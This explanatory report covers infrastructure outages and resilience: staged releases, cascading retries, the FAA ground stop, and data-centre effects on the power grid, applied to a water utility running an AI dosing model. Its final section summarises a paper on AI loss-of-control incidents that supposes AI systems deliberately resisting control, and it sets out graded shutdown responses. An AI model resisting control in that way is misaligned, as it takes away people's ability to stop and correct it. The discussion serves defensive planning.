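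CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, but computers that crashed whenever they started couldn't download the correction. Staff had to restart many of them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. The main missing defence was a staged release, in which a company sends an update to a few machines and checks them before sending it to more. CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, but not files like this one. If it had sent the file to 1% of the affected computers first, it might have crashed 85,000 instead of 8.5 million.

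Cloudflare had a similar failure on 18 November 2025, this time with a file for an AI system. Its bot detector is a machine-learning model that estimates how likely each web request is to come from a program rather than a person. The file lists the characteristics, called features, that the model uses. Cloudflare rebuilt it every few minutes and sent it across its network. According to the company's report, a change to database permissions caused duplicate entries in the file. It normally listed about 60 features, and the software that read it allowed 200. When the duplicates pushed the file over that limit, the software crashed, and visitors to many websites got error pages.

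At first the database produced a mixture of good and bad files, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers suspected an attack. They eventually restored an older file, and most traffic was flowing by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the trouble began. An older version of Cloudflare's system didn't crash, but it gave every request a bot score of zero, even though the model had not changed. Customers who blocked suspected bots could therefore have turned away real visitors. Cloudflare needed to release the file in stages and to have software that kept using the last good file when a new one was invalid.

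The utility's supplier could update one of the twelve works first, then two, then three at a time, and wait a day after each stage. The last three works would get the update four days after the first. Waiting helps only if the fault appears before the update reaches the remaining works. A crash would show within minutes and a low dose would show in the next day's laboratory results, but a model that fails only in floods could be running at all twelve works before the next flood.

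Automatic rollback returns a machine to the previous software version when the machine fails a check, such as by missing three settings in a row. A separate program that the update can't alter should perform the rollback, so that it still works if the dosing computer crashes. Rollback may fail if the update has changed stored data into a format the old version can't read.

The main drawback of staging is delay, which matters most for security fixes. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a Google report that hackers use language models to work backwards from a security patch to the weakness it repairs. Publishing a fix can therefore increase the danger to anyone who hasn't installed it. Rushing is also risky. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, blamed a National Security Agency outage in November 2026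 on urgent patching, after which some systems did "not come back up". For an urgent fix, the utility could cut each wait from a day to an hour. This would still catch an update that crashes the computer, and the last works would get the fix after four hours.

### A shared control service

A control service is software that manages other computers, for example by starting servers or setting where programs send traffic. If it fails, it can make healthy machines unreachable.

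Late on 19 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's AWS stopped programs from making new connections to DynamoDB, a database service, in northern Virginia. Programs find a service by looking up its address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. Three copies of an AWS program, each in a different zone (one or more data centres with separate power and networks), maintained DynamoDB's address record. According to AWS's report, one copy ran late and replaced a newer set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set as part of a routine clean-up, which left the record empty. The databases were still running, but programs couldn't make new connections to them until engineers restored the record by hand, about two and a half hours later.

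The three copies were there for redundancy, but they could all change the same record. The system didn't isolate them from one another, and it had no check to stop an outdated set of addresses from replacing a newer one.

Operators can isolate faults by dividing a service into cells. Each cell is a complete copy of the system, with its own servers, database and settings, and serves only some of the users. The utility could divide its twelve works equally among four cells, so that a corrupt settings database would affect only three of them. Cells require more equipment and maintenance than a single pool of servers. The pool might need one spare server, whereas four cells would need four, and staff would have four systems to maintain. A fault in anything the cells share, such as a login service or the tool that sends updates, can still disable them all.

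AWS's regions are large cells of this kind. The empty record was confined to one region, but that region had a great many customers.

### Surviving the loss of a site

According to AWS, customers had trouble starting new servers in the region for much of the disruption, while servers already running stayed healthy. A recovery plan that depended on starting replacement servers would have failed during that time. The alternative is to keep enough capacity running at all times to survive the loss of a site, which engineers call static stability.

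With n sites of equal size, any n − 1 of them must be able to carry the full load, so each needs capacity for 1/(n − 1) of it:

| Sites | Capacity at each site | Total capacity | Capacity beyond the normal load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% of the load | 200% | 100% |
| 3 | 50% | 150% | 50% |
| 4 | 33% | 133% | 33% |

Using more sites reduces the spare capacity needed, but each site adds running costs and another place where equipment can fail. The utility can get a similar benefit cheaply by having each dosing computer store its last valid settings. The computer can then keep working when the central settings server fails, although it won't receive a new chlorine target until the server is back.

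The loss may also have a physical cause, such as a fire, a flood or a power failure. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) describes a power event at a Google Cloud data centre in London on 20 October 2026. It began in one zone but affected 38 services and disrupted banking apps, court video systems and deliveries. Customers of the finance company Revolut had trouble with card payments and transfers across Europe. Each service could have stayed available if a copy had already been running in another zone and hadn't depended on anything in the first.

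### Retries that multiply the load

A program that gets no answer to a request usually sends it again. This works well for a brief fault, but the requests multiply when several layers of software each retry.

Suppose the control room's software requests an alarm summary from a gateway, the gateway calls the AI provider's front end, and the front end calls a model server. Each of the three callers makes up to three attempts. If the model server never responds, each caller uses all three attempts on every request it handles, so the model server receives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests for one alarm summary.

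The increase is smaller if some attempts succeed. If each attempt fails independently with probability f, the average number reaching the model server is (1 − f²⁷)/(1 − f):

| Attempts that fail | Average attempts per original request |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 9.4 |
| 100% | 27 |

Retries therefore add the most work when the server is least able to do it. Cutting each layer to two attempts would reduce the maximum from 27 attempts to eight, and letting only one layer retry would reduce it to three.

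### Overload that outlasts its cause

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for an overload that continues after its trigger has gone. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. A server can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Other work on the same machine temporarily cuts its capacity to 600, so requests start to time out and users' software retries them, which doubles the load to 1,400. When the other work ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load stays at 1,400 because requests keep timing out and being retried.

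A server can stay busy while doing almost no useful work. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes this continuing long after the original problem has ended. One reason is that the server spends its time answering retries of requests it has already served.

AWS had a failure of this kind after it repaired DynamoDB's DNS record. A program that manages the region's physical servers holds a short-term lease on each one, and many leases had expired while the database was unreachable. The program tried to renew them all, but there were so many that renewals timed out before they finished, which created more work. AWS calls this congestive collapse. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart some of the program's computers. They re-established the leases about three hours after the database recovered, but a backlog of network changes followed, and customers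 couldn't start new servers normally until 1:50 p.m. Pacific Time, more than 11 hours after the DNS repair. AWS lacked an adequate limit on queued work and promised to add one based on the length of the queue.

Huang and colleagues found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including at least four of AWS's 15 major outages over about a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the 22. The sample shows that large, experienced companies have metastable failures repeatedly. It can't be used to estimate what share of all outages are metastable, because the researchers worked mostly from public incident reports, which over-represent serious outages and often omit details.

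Operators often accept the danger because it saves money. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, which stores recent answers, handles 90% of requests, the system can serve 3,000 a second. But if the cache fails at that load, the database gets ten times as many requests as it can handle.

In a blog post, Brooker (2021) praised the paper by Bronson and colleagues but thought it overstated how new the idea was, since similar problems were already well known in control systems and health care. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, object that the usual account describes overload without explaining it. They argue that the cause is a loop between parts whose recovery attempts disturb one another. This can happen without overload, as it did at a gaming company where the number of active servers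 kept swinging up and down.

### Breaking the loop

The simplest way to weaken the loop is to limit retries. A retry budget might cap retries at 10% of the original traffic. In the example from Huang and colleagues, the load would then peak at 770 requests a second instead of 1,400, and the server would catch up once its capacity returned to 1,000. However, some requests that would have succeeded on another attempt would fail.

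With exponential backoff, a program waits longer before each retry, perhaps one second, then two, then four. Adding a random delay keeps programs from retrying at the same time. If all twelve dosing computers lose their connection to the settings server and retry exactly ten seconds later, their requests arrive together. If each computer instead waits a random time of up to a minute, the requests arrive about five seconds apart on average. Some computers will wait longer than necessary, which is acceptable when fetching new settings but not when sending a low-chlorine alarm.

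Farahbakhsh and colleagues simulated a server that could handle 35 requests per time step and normally received 30, with a retry every four steps. After a mild surge the backlog cleared, but after a severe one it kept growing even though demand had returned to normal. Exponential backoff removed the failure, but they preferred having the server handle original requests before retries, because this could also remove the failure without the extra waiting that backoff adds. Limiting the number of retries did not remove the failure on its own, so the utility shouldn't assume that a limit of three attempts makes it safe.

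A circuit breaker stops requests to a service that is failing. The utility's software might stop calling the alarm assistant after five failures in a row, show engineers the raw alarms, and send one test request every 30 seconds until the assistant answers. This gives the assistant time to recover and lets engineers see the alarms without waiting for it. But a breaker can cut off a service that is partly working. If one of the provider's four servers fails and the breaker treats them as one service, five requests in a row that reach the failed server could block access to the three healthy ones.

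Load shedding means refusing some work so that the rest finishes on time. Suppose the utility's alarm server can process 60 messages a minute, but during a storm it receives 90 a minute, of which 30 are alarms and 60 are routine status reports. If it handles them in order of arrival, the queue grows by 30 a minute. After ten minutes, 300 messages are waiting and a new alarm takes five minutes to get through, which is the longest delay the utility allows for a low-chlorine alarm. If the server handles alarms first and discards half the status reports, it can process every alarm without the delay growing.

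Shedding load means losing some work, and someone has to decide in advance which work that should be. Departments may label everything urgent if they choose for themselves. The rules are worth preparing because engineers shed load directly to recover in more than 55% of the cases Huang and colleagues studied. One of these cases began with a power loss at AWS in 2014. Retries prolonged the failure of a database service, which lasted more than four hours, and engineers recovered the service by shedding load and restarting servers.

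Tests alone are unlikely to find every system that can fail this way. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues explain in *Analyzing metastable failures* that there are too many combinations of settings and conditions to try, so they propose first using mathematical models and simulations to choose which ones to test. The utility could start with a calculation like the one for three layers of retries, because engineers can do it from the settings alone.

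### The US ground stop of November 2026

On Friday 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted most flights nationwide because radar and communications had become unreliable. The problems began around 3:30 p.m. Eastern Time and affected 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude traffic, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Some radar feeds and radio frequencies kept working throughout. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though the FAA says the ground stop didn't directly cause all of the cancellations.

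The FAA traced the network instability to about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which overwhelmed older equipment. The contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router (a device that directs network traffic) at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. A radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where equipment had been replaced about three weeks earlier, was also involved. The network stabilised after L3Harris blocked both sites.

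FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress a fuller explanation on 1 December, based on a preliminary analysis and reported in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. He said a technician had tried and failed to install the El Dorado router on 21 October. When the technician tried again on 13 November, he didn't know that a fault in the main fibre-optic line was preventing the router from configuring itself. Bedford said the technician "ultimately forced it through", which set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line. The Associated Press's *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) adds that controllers had intermittent trouble on both their primary and backup lines.

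L3Harris instead attributes the problem to an incompatibility between two types of router, which it says a recent change from copper to fibre made worse, and has asked the manufacturer for a software change. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the manufacturer had earlier said its device worked as the installer configured it. All three organisations have an interest in who is blamed. On 2 December, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators that inadequate network monitoring had also contributed, according to Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*. He said L3Harris had not watched the network closely enough during the work and that the FAA needed to improve its own monitoring.

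In these accounts, officials do not name AI as a cause, and the FAA found no indication of a cyberattack. The FAA had recently begun introducing an AI-enhanced tool called SMART, but *FAA issues nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports* (Rose, Kim and Chappell, 2026) reports that its maker denied any connection. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI tools might have overwhelmed older systems in the recent outages. According to IBTimes UK's *'15 Days Until America Goes Dark'*, however, he was repeating an idea from an unnamed contact in the technology industry, so his remark is not evidence that AI caused the outages.

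The FAA was already introducing the new routers gradually. FedScoop reports that L3Harris had installed 400 of the more than 3,600 planned, and 69 of those 400 were in operation. A staged release limits how many machines have a new fault, but not how much of the network one faulty machine can disrupt. The network lacked isolation and a limit on how many connection attempts one site could send to the rest of it. The FAA has since paused further installations and, on about 60 similar routers, disabled the function that caused the flooding.

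### Public alarm and the number of outages

The ground stop came during a week of trouble at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and other large organisations. Viral posts warned of a coming US internet shutdown, and some shoppers bought emergency supplies. IBTimes UK counted 13 reported faults between 11 and 18 November, but four were based only on customers' reports, and two of the banks involved said their systems were working normally. Fact-checkers found no planned shutdown. The date in some posts was the backup date for a test of the national emergency alert system.

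Rob Karas, an official at CISA, told a conference that his team had compared that week's outages with those of the previous 52 weeks and found they "were up a little bit," but not significantly (MeriTalk, 2026). The article doesn't include the figures or his team's definition of an outage.

Downdetector's data helps explain why the public reaction differed from his finding. According to *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026), Downdetector received nearly six million US reports in the seven days to 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year. Yet it recorded only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five. A few failures that each affected many people could produce both figures. The number of reports also depends on how worried people are, so news of one outage may lead more people to report the next.

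AI may still have contributed indirectly to some of the other outages. Walker describes organisations hurrying to repair old code because AI can now find and exploit weaknesses quickly. AI also helps engineers write new code faster than reviewers can check it. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, doubts that either explains the November outages. She calls them cascading failures, a decades-old problem, and compares them to a broken traffic light that gridlocks the surrounding streets.

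## Keeping AI data centres from destabilising the power grid

Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI data centres and the power grid depend on each other. Equipment inside data centres can disturb the grid that supplies the water utility's pumps when many data centres stop drawing power at once, or when thousands of chips training an AI model raise and lower their power use together.

### Why losing demand can be as bad as losing supply

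A grid stores very little electricity, so power stations must produce almost exactly what customers use, second by second. In North America, the current alternates 60 times a second, a frequency of 60 hertz (Hz), and large generators spin in step with it. If a power station fails, the remaining generators make up the shortfall from the energy of their rotation and slow down. If a large customer disconnects, the generators have surplus energy and speed up. A large enough change in speed, in either direction, can damage equipment or make protective devices disconnect generators.

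Until the generators' controls respond, the frequency changes at a rate of f × ΔP ÷ 2E, where f is the frequency, ΔP is the surplus or shortfall in power, and E is the energy stored in the spinning machines. On a 60 Hz grid where E is 400,000 megawatt-seconds, if customers using 1,500 megawatts (MW) disconnect, the frequency starts to rise by 60 × 1,500 ÷ 800,000, or about 0.11 Hz a second. If a 1,500 MW power station fails, it falls at about the same rate.

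A sudden loss of load can also cause an excessive rise in voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through the lines. Heavily loaded lines lose voltage along their length, so operators connect devices called capacitors to raise it. If the load suddenly disappears, the capacitors keep raising the voltage.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the grid. According to its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, the industry has long planned for sudden losses of generation, but not for losing large amounts of demand at once.

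### Six voltage dips in 82 seconds

At about 7 p.m. Eastern Time on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed and caused a lasting fault. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and several other states, says this happened in the area served by the utility Dominion Energy.

Protective switches cut off the line within a fraction of a second. Many line faults are brief, such as a branch touching a wire, so automatic equipment then reconnects the line in case the fault has gone. Here it hadn't. Each end of the line made three attempts, and the first attempts coincided, so the area had six voltage dips in all:

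| Dip | Seconds after the first dip | Duration in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 |

During the dips, nearby voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. Data centres prepare for this with uninterruptible power supplies, which instantly switch the computers to batteries or a spinning flywheel. Battery systems usually return to the grid soon after the voltage recovers. But some of these sites had a control scheme that counted dips. It typically moved a site to backup power after three dips in a minute and kept it there until staff reconnected it by hand.

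About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and didn't return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all of it from data centres, and the utility's own equipment disconnected none of it.

The frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 107% of normal, and operators switched off some capacitors to lower it. NERC judged that neither rise threatened reliability. Its review doesn't break down what the data centres were computing, so the event is evidence about their power equipment rather than about AI in particular.

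### How sensible settings became a shared hazard

These sites had no obvious reason to choose different settings. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an AWS electrical engineer giving his own views, explains that switching to a battery costs a data centre nothing, while losing a rack of servers is very expensive. Designers therefore set the equipment to switch early.

The grid barely changes if one 60 MW data centre disconnects during a voltage dip, but it loses 1,500 MW of demand if 25 do so at once. Savalia says companies copied standard designs from one campus to the next, so many sites now react to the same dip in the same way. Their shared protection design makes this a common-cause failure.

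The timing of the utility's attempts to reconnect the line also helped trigger the counting scheme. The six dips came in three pairs. If the pairs had been more than a minute apart, no minute would have contained three dips and the scheme wouldn't have triggered. However, that spacing would sometimes keep the line out of service longer after a brief fault. NERC advises grid operators to consider such losses when they set reconnection times. Savalia wants utilities to publish those times, because data centre operators can't coordinate their settings with a reconnection sequence they don't know.

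A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. According to Dominion's preliminary findings, reported by PJM, one line in Northern Virginia had a mechanical failure, after which data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. This raised the voltage, which led data centres using another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 MW, or 3.8%, slightly less than the two amounts combined.

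The second wave is worrying because it shows that disconnections can cause further disconnections. PJM's operators restored the balance within nine minutes, well under the 30 minutes NERC allows. PJM said in August that the grid had suffered no significant reliability impacts, but in November, when it was asking for new rules, it said the event had posed serious threats. Both statements can be true, but the evidence so far is of large disturbances that operators controlled, not blackouts.

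### Power swings from AI training

Even if every data centre stays connected, training a large AI model can also cause large swings in power demand. Tens of thousands of chips each process some of the data, then pause to exchange results. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, presents power readings from a large training job. A chip's power use can be close to its maximum while it computes and close to idle during the exchange. Because the chips work in step, their swings add up instead of cancelling out, and the total can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts, according to the paper.

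Regular swings in power demand can be more dangerous than a single swing of the same size. Parts of the grid have natural frequencies at which small, well-timed pushes build up into large oscillations. In the training job, most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or from once every five seconds to three times a second. According to the paper, the natural frequencies of long transmission lines are below 1 Hz and those of neighbouring generators are about 1 to 2.5 Hz, so training could cause oscillations in either. The shafts of large turbines twist at about 7 Hz and above, which is above the range of the strongest measured swings, so the paper's warning about shaft damage has less direct support.

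Its main example of a real oscillation came from a power station in Florida, where a faulty generating unit caused swings of about 200 MW in January 2019 until operators took it out of service, without serious disruption. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists "significant oscillations" that develop within seconds among the reasons for its warning about computing loads. Power stations can't follow changes that fast. The chip maker NVIDIA says they can take from one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand.

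### Three ways to smooth the swings

Suppose a training job uses 100 MW for four seconds, then 40 MW for one second while the chips exchange results, and repeats this cycle. It uses 88 MW on average.

One remedy is to run extra calculations during the lulls. Choukse and colleagues built software called Firefly that does this and slowed training by less than 5%. However, Firefly has to monitor the chips every millisecond, and a fault in the extra calculations can crash the training job.

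NVIDIA's GB200 chips can instead hold their power use above a set floor. With a floor of 90%, the job in the example would never fall below 90 MW, and its average would rise by about 11%, to 98 MW. In a simulation based on the measured training job, the increase was 10.5%. The chips can also briefly exceed their normal maximum by 10%, so their power use still varies by at least 20%. That would be too much for a utility that allowed a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW.

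A battery avoids most of this waste. It would charge at 48 MW during the one-second lull and supply 12 MW during the next four seconds, so the grid would see a steady 88 MW. This takes only 48 megajoules of storage, or about 13 kilowatt-hours. If the utility allows demand to fall by only 1 MW a second, the site must gradually reduce its draw over 88 seconds after the job stops. Absorbing the energy drawn in that time would take about 1,080 kilowatt-hours of storage, 80 times as much.

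The paper therefore recommends using batteries in the server racks for the regular power swings and the chips' own controls for starting and stopping. This division is reasonable, but the paper's battery results are simulated, and NVIDIA sells the chips.

### Other remedies, and who pays

Smoothing wouldn't have prevented the events in Virginia, which began when protective equipment switched sites to backup power. Those sites need voltage ride-through, the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance. A ride-through rule should also cover high voltage, which triggered the second wave in 2026.

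Sites that disconnect need to return gradually. At 60 MW a minute, the 1,260 MW lost in 2024 would take 21 minutes to reconnect. A ramp limit, which caps how quickly demand may rise or fall, can enforce this and can also apply to the start and end of training jobs.

| Remedy | Main drawback | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage ride-through | Some existing equipment can't do it | Data centre owner |
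| Staggered reconnection | Some sites run longer on backup generators | Data centre owner |
| Ramp limits | Jobs start and stop more slowly, or the site needs storage | Data centre owner or AI developer |
| Batteries in server racks | Equipment cost and space | Data centre owner |
| Smoothing in software | Wasted energy and slower training | AI developer |
| Smoothing on the chip | Wasted energy and limited range | Data centre owner or AI developer |

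Owners can pass these costs on to their customers. Utilities also pay for studies, recording equipment and changes to their lines, and they commonly recover these costs through electricity bills. *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Virginia has ordered data centre operators to pay for their own dedicated grid infrastructure. Doing nothing also imposes costs on other customers. If a voltage spike stopped the pumps at several treatment works, the water utility would have to pay for the recovery even though its equipment hadn't caused the fault.

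### Rules in force and proposals

According to POWER Magazine, Texas regulators approved ride-through rules for large loads in July 2026, and the rules took effect on 1 August in the area run by the grid operator ERCOT.

On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level, but the actions it calls for aren't mandatory. The alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), sets out seven "essential actions" for grid companies, such as collecting data centres' protection settings and testing new sites with voltage 10% above and below normal. The companies had to report on their progress by 3 August, but they face no penalties for not taking the actions.

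On 16 July 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued its *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)*, which requires NERC to submit a first set of standards by 31 December 2026 and a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. The order doesn't itself impose technical requirements on data centres.

Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November. NERC's (2026) published drafts for comment cover studies, operating data, communications and coordination of protection settings. PJM says this first phase won't set minimum ride-through requirements, which it expects in 2027. Texas RE, the regional reliability body for Texas, estimated that FERC would approve the first phase in early 2027.

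The proposed NERC standards would cover computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). NERC's draft criteria in May started at 20 MW and 60 kilovolts. The higher thresholds spare smaller operators the expense of complying, but 20 uncovered sites of 40 MW with identical settings could still disconnect together, removing 800 MW of load from the grid.

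PJM (2026) asked FERC to let its ride-through rules take effect sooner, on 16 January 2027, for computing loads of 50 MW or more. New sites would have to comply before connecting, and existing ones would have at least a year. PJM believes these rules would have reduced the effects of the July 2026 event if data centres had followed them. It has yet to propose ramp limits. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) describes other operators' proposals on flexible demand, customers supplying their own generating capacity, and clearer costs. These mainly concern who gets power and who pays for it, rather than how equipment behaves during a fault.

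### What data centre operators object to

The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told SAN (*Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*) that NERC's guidance should respect the limits of data centre equipment and not single out one industry. The second point has some force, because NERC's 2024 review mentions similar incidents involving oil and gas sites. A rule based on a site's size and behaviour would cover those sites too. But data centres are growing quickly, and NERC found that grid models couldn't predict how 77% of the data centre load it evaluated would respond to a disturbance.

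Savalia supports ride-through but agrees it will be expensive. Some sites need new firmware, others need design changes that take years, and some existing equipment can't comply. He also warns that planners assume the worst when they lack data. Under ERCOT's guidance, they should treat a site with uncertain settings as disconnecting whenever voltage stays below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and not reconnecting during the simulation. All six dips in 2024 were deeper and longer than that. An owner who can document that a site would stay connected through such a dip can have planners model its real capability instead.

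## Rehearsing failures, responding and restoring service

NERC has told grid companies to test how new data centres behave, and the water utility should test its own plans. The utility calculated that two extra operators could reach the control room in 90 minutes and restart each works in 45 minutes, but nobody has timed them doing either.

### Three levels of rehearsal

The cheapest rehearsal is a discussion exercise. A facilitator describes a failure one step at a time, and staff explain what they would do and whom they would call. The utility might learn in an afternoon that two managers each expect the other to decide whether to close a works. The exercise puts the water supply in almost no danger, but it can't show whether a valve has seized or how long a journey takes, and managers may mistake a good discussion for a working plan. If the discussion reveals an existing danger, such as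 an empty on-call rota for that night, the facilitator should stop so someone can fix it.

A planned switch tests the fallback by having operators take one works off the dosing model on an agreed date and run it by hand for a shift. This measures their speed and accuracy, and shows whether the pumps and the printed dosing table still work. A wrong dose could reach real customers, so the utility should start in dry weather with full tanks. Operators should return dosing to the model if chlorine at the outlet falls below 0.4 milligrams per litre, if the tanks hold less than six hours' supply, or if a real emergency begins elsewhere. Because everyone knows the date, the switch doesn't test whether staff would notice a failure or answer the phone at night.

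In fault injection, which software companies call chaos engineering, engineers deliberately cause a fault in a live system to see whether it keeps working. They first write down what they expect, which at the utility might be that every low-chlorine alarm will reach the control room screen within five minutes when the alarm assistant goes offline. They then block the assistant's connection for ten minutes without warning the shift, and restore it at once if an alarm is late. The test might reveal that the screen needs the same login service as the assistant.

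Fault injection, or deliberately causing a failure to test how a system responds, can cause a real outage. An automatic timer should end the test in case the fault also cuts off the engineers' access to the system. At a water utility, engineers shouldn't alter the actual chlorine dose, because customers would drink the water. They can instead feed false readings to a copy of the dosing model that isn't connected to a pump.

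### An exercise for a storm

The utility's worst case combines several failures, so one exercise should combine them too. The organisers choose a dry day with full tanks, and a separate crew runs the real service throughout. They replay 300 alarms from an old storm on training screens and simulate the river, the drift and the closures, but they make real calls to off-duty operators.

In the simulation, the chlorine sensor at one treatment works reads higher and higher, so the dosing model keeps cutting the dose. The true chlorine level at the outlet starts at 0.5 milligrams per litre and falls by 0.002 a minute, much faster than it would in reality. After 25 minutes it reaches 0.45, and an alarm goes off because a second sensor's reading differs from the first. It reaches the utility's lower limit of 0.3 after 100 minutes.

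Staff have only 15 minutes from the alarm to act, rather than 75, because water spends about an hour in the contact tank and the water that leaves at minute 100 received its chlorine at minute 40. Changing over to the simple controller takes five of those 15 minutes. Staff can't rely on the automatic monitor, because its trigger level is too low for flood water, which loses more chlorine in the tank.

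| Minute | What the organisers do | Pass | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut off the alarm assistant and replay the storm alarms | Staff open the list sorted by type within five minutes | Staff wait for the summaries to return |
| 25 | Slip the sensor alarm in among the others | The simple controller is running the pump by minute 40 | Staff trust the main sensor because it still shows 0.5 |
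| 45 | Announce that sensors at all twelve works are suspect and the flood needs more chlorine than the simple controllers add | By minute 60, staff have called two operators and named six works to close | Someone waits for a manager's permission |
| 150 | Check who has arrived | Both operators are in the control room | One didn't answer the phone |
| 180 | Ask each new operator to restart one works for real, one after the other | Each restart takes 45 minutes or less | A valve sticks, or the dosing table is out of date |
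| 270 | Reconnect the assistant with one chlorine order unconfirmed | Staff check with the supplier before the assistant can order again | The supplier receives a second order |

If each operator can restart three works one after another at that speed, the last of the six would reopen at minute 315. Tanks holding six hours' supply at minute 60 would last until minute 420. The crew running the real service can stop the exercise at any time, and must stop it if the real chlorine level falls below 0.4 or a storm warning arrives.

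The remedy for a failed exercise may be a change in design rather than more practice. If staff miss the alarm at minute 25, the utility could send sensor disagreements straight to the main screen, as it already does with low-chlorine alarms.

### What to do first in a real incident

The shift engineer should get the water under control before investigating the cause, by handing the pump to the simple controller, or to an operator if the flood is too severe for the controller. Investigating first could easily use up the ten minutes available for a decision.

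The next step is to isolate the AI by blocking the dosing model's commands to the pump and, if the alarm assistant can act as an agent, revoking its login. Eurasia Review's opinion column *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* warns that one identity service may control the agent, the override and the backup application. Losing that service would disable all three. A physical switch at each site avoids this problem. It should cut off the model's commands but leave the sensors and the simple controller running.

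Staff should then preserve the logs before anyone restarts a computer, because a restart can erase evidence. They need the model's version and settings, its sensor readings and doses, and every document the assistant read and every command it gave. If a dosing computer keeps only 48 hours of readings, a team that waits from Friday night until Monday morning will lose Friday's readings. However, staff shouldn't delay making the water safe in order to copy logs.

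They also have to notify the health authority, hospitals, the model's supplier and the AI provider. If under-treated water may already have left a works, a second person should make these calls immediately, while the engineer deals with the pump. The utility needs a printed list of telephone numbers in case its email is down.

Once the process is stable, managers can decide whether to shut anything down. If they close one waterworks at 10 p.m. with six hours of water in the tanks, they have to reopen it by 4 a.m. If they close all twelve because one model is suspect, every district faces that deadline. Whoever orders a closure should therefore set a time for reopening and name the person responsible for it.

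### When the shutdown does the damage

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) applies this concern to far larger emergencies. It proposes how to respond when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It distinguishes accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to intervene, from cases where an AI deliberately resists control.

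For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading. These should fail safe, so that if the breaker itself is compromised the AI is disconnected. At the utility, that disconnection should start the simple controller rather than close the works. Against an adversary, he recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity, each maintained until someone verifies that the threat has gone. He sorts responses into three classes:

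| Class | What the response restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Isolating a single AI system |
| 1 | Infrastructure that AI needs, such as networks | Shutting down a cloud region |
| 2 | Critical infrastructure over a wide area | Cutting off electricity |

Each class of response harms people who have nothing to do with the AI. Gruetzemacher writes that a Class 2 shutdown would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. He therefore proposes using a class only when the incident does about as much damage as the response would. If cutting a region's network for a day would cost $200 million, an incident expected to cost $20 million wouldn't justify it, but one expected to cost $2 billion would.

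If preparation allowed shops, hospitals and utilities to keep working without the network, the shutdown might cost only $50 million, and officials could justify ordering it earlier. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to act when they know the harm will be manageable.

A network shutdown would also harm the water utility. During manual operation, its staff set the pumps from the control room, so without the network it would need an operator at each works. Covering twelve works in two 12-hour shifts takes 24 people a day, and the utility has only 20 trained operators. It could train more or decide in advance which works to close.

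The paper also distinguishes containing a threat from removing it. If officials reconnect the network while the AI can still run, they face the same threat again. The paper suggests that systems restart in a "safe mode" for diagnostics and stay in it until staff have verified that the threat is gone.

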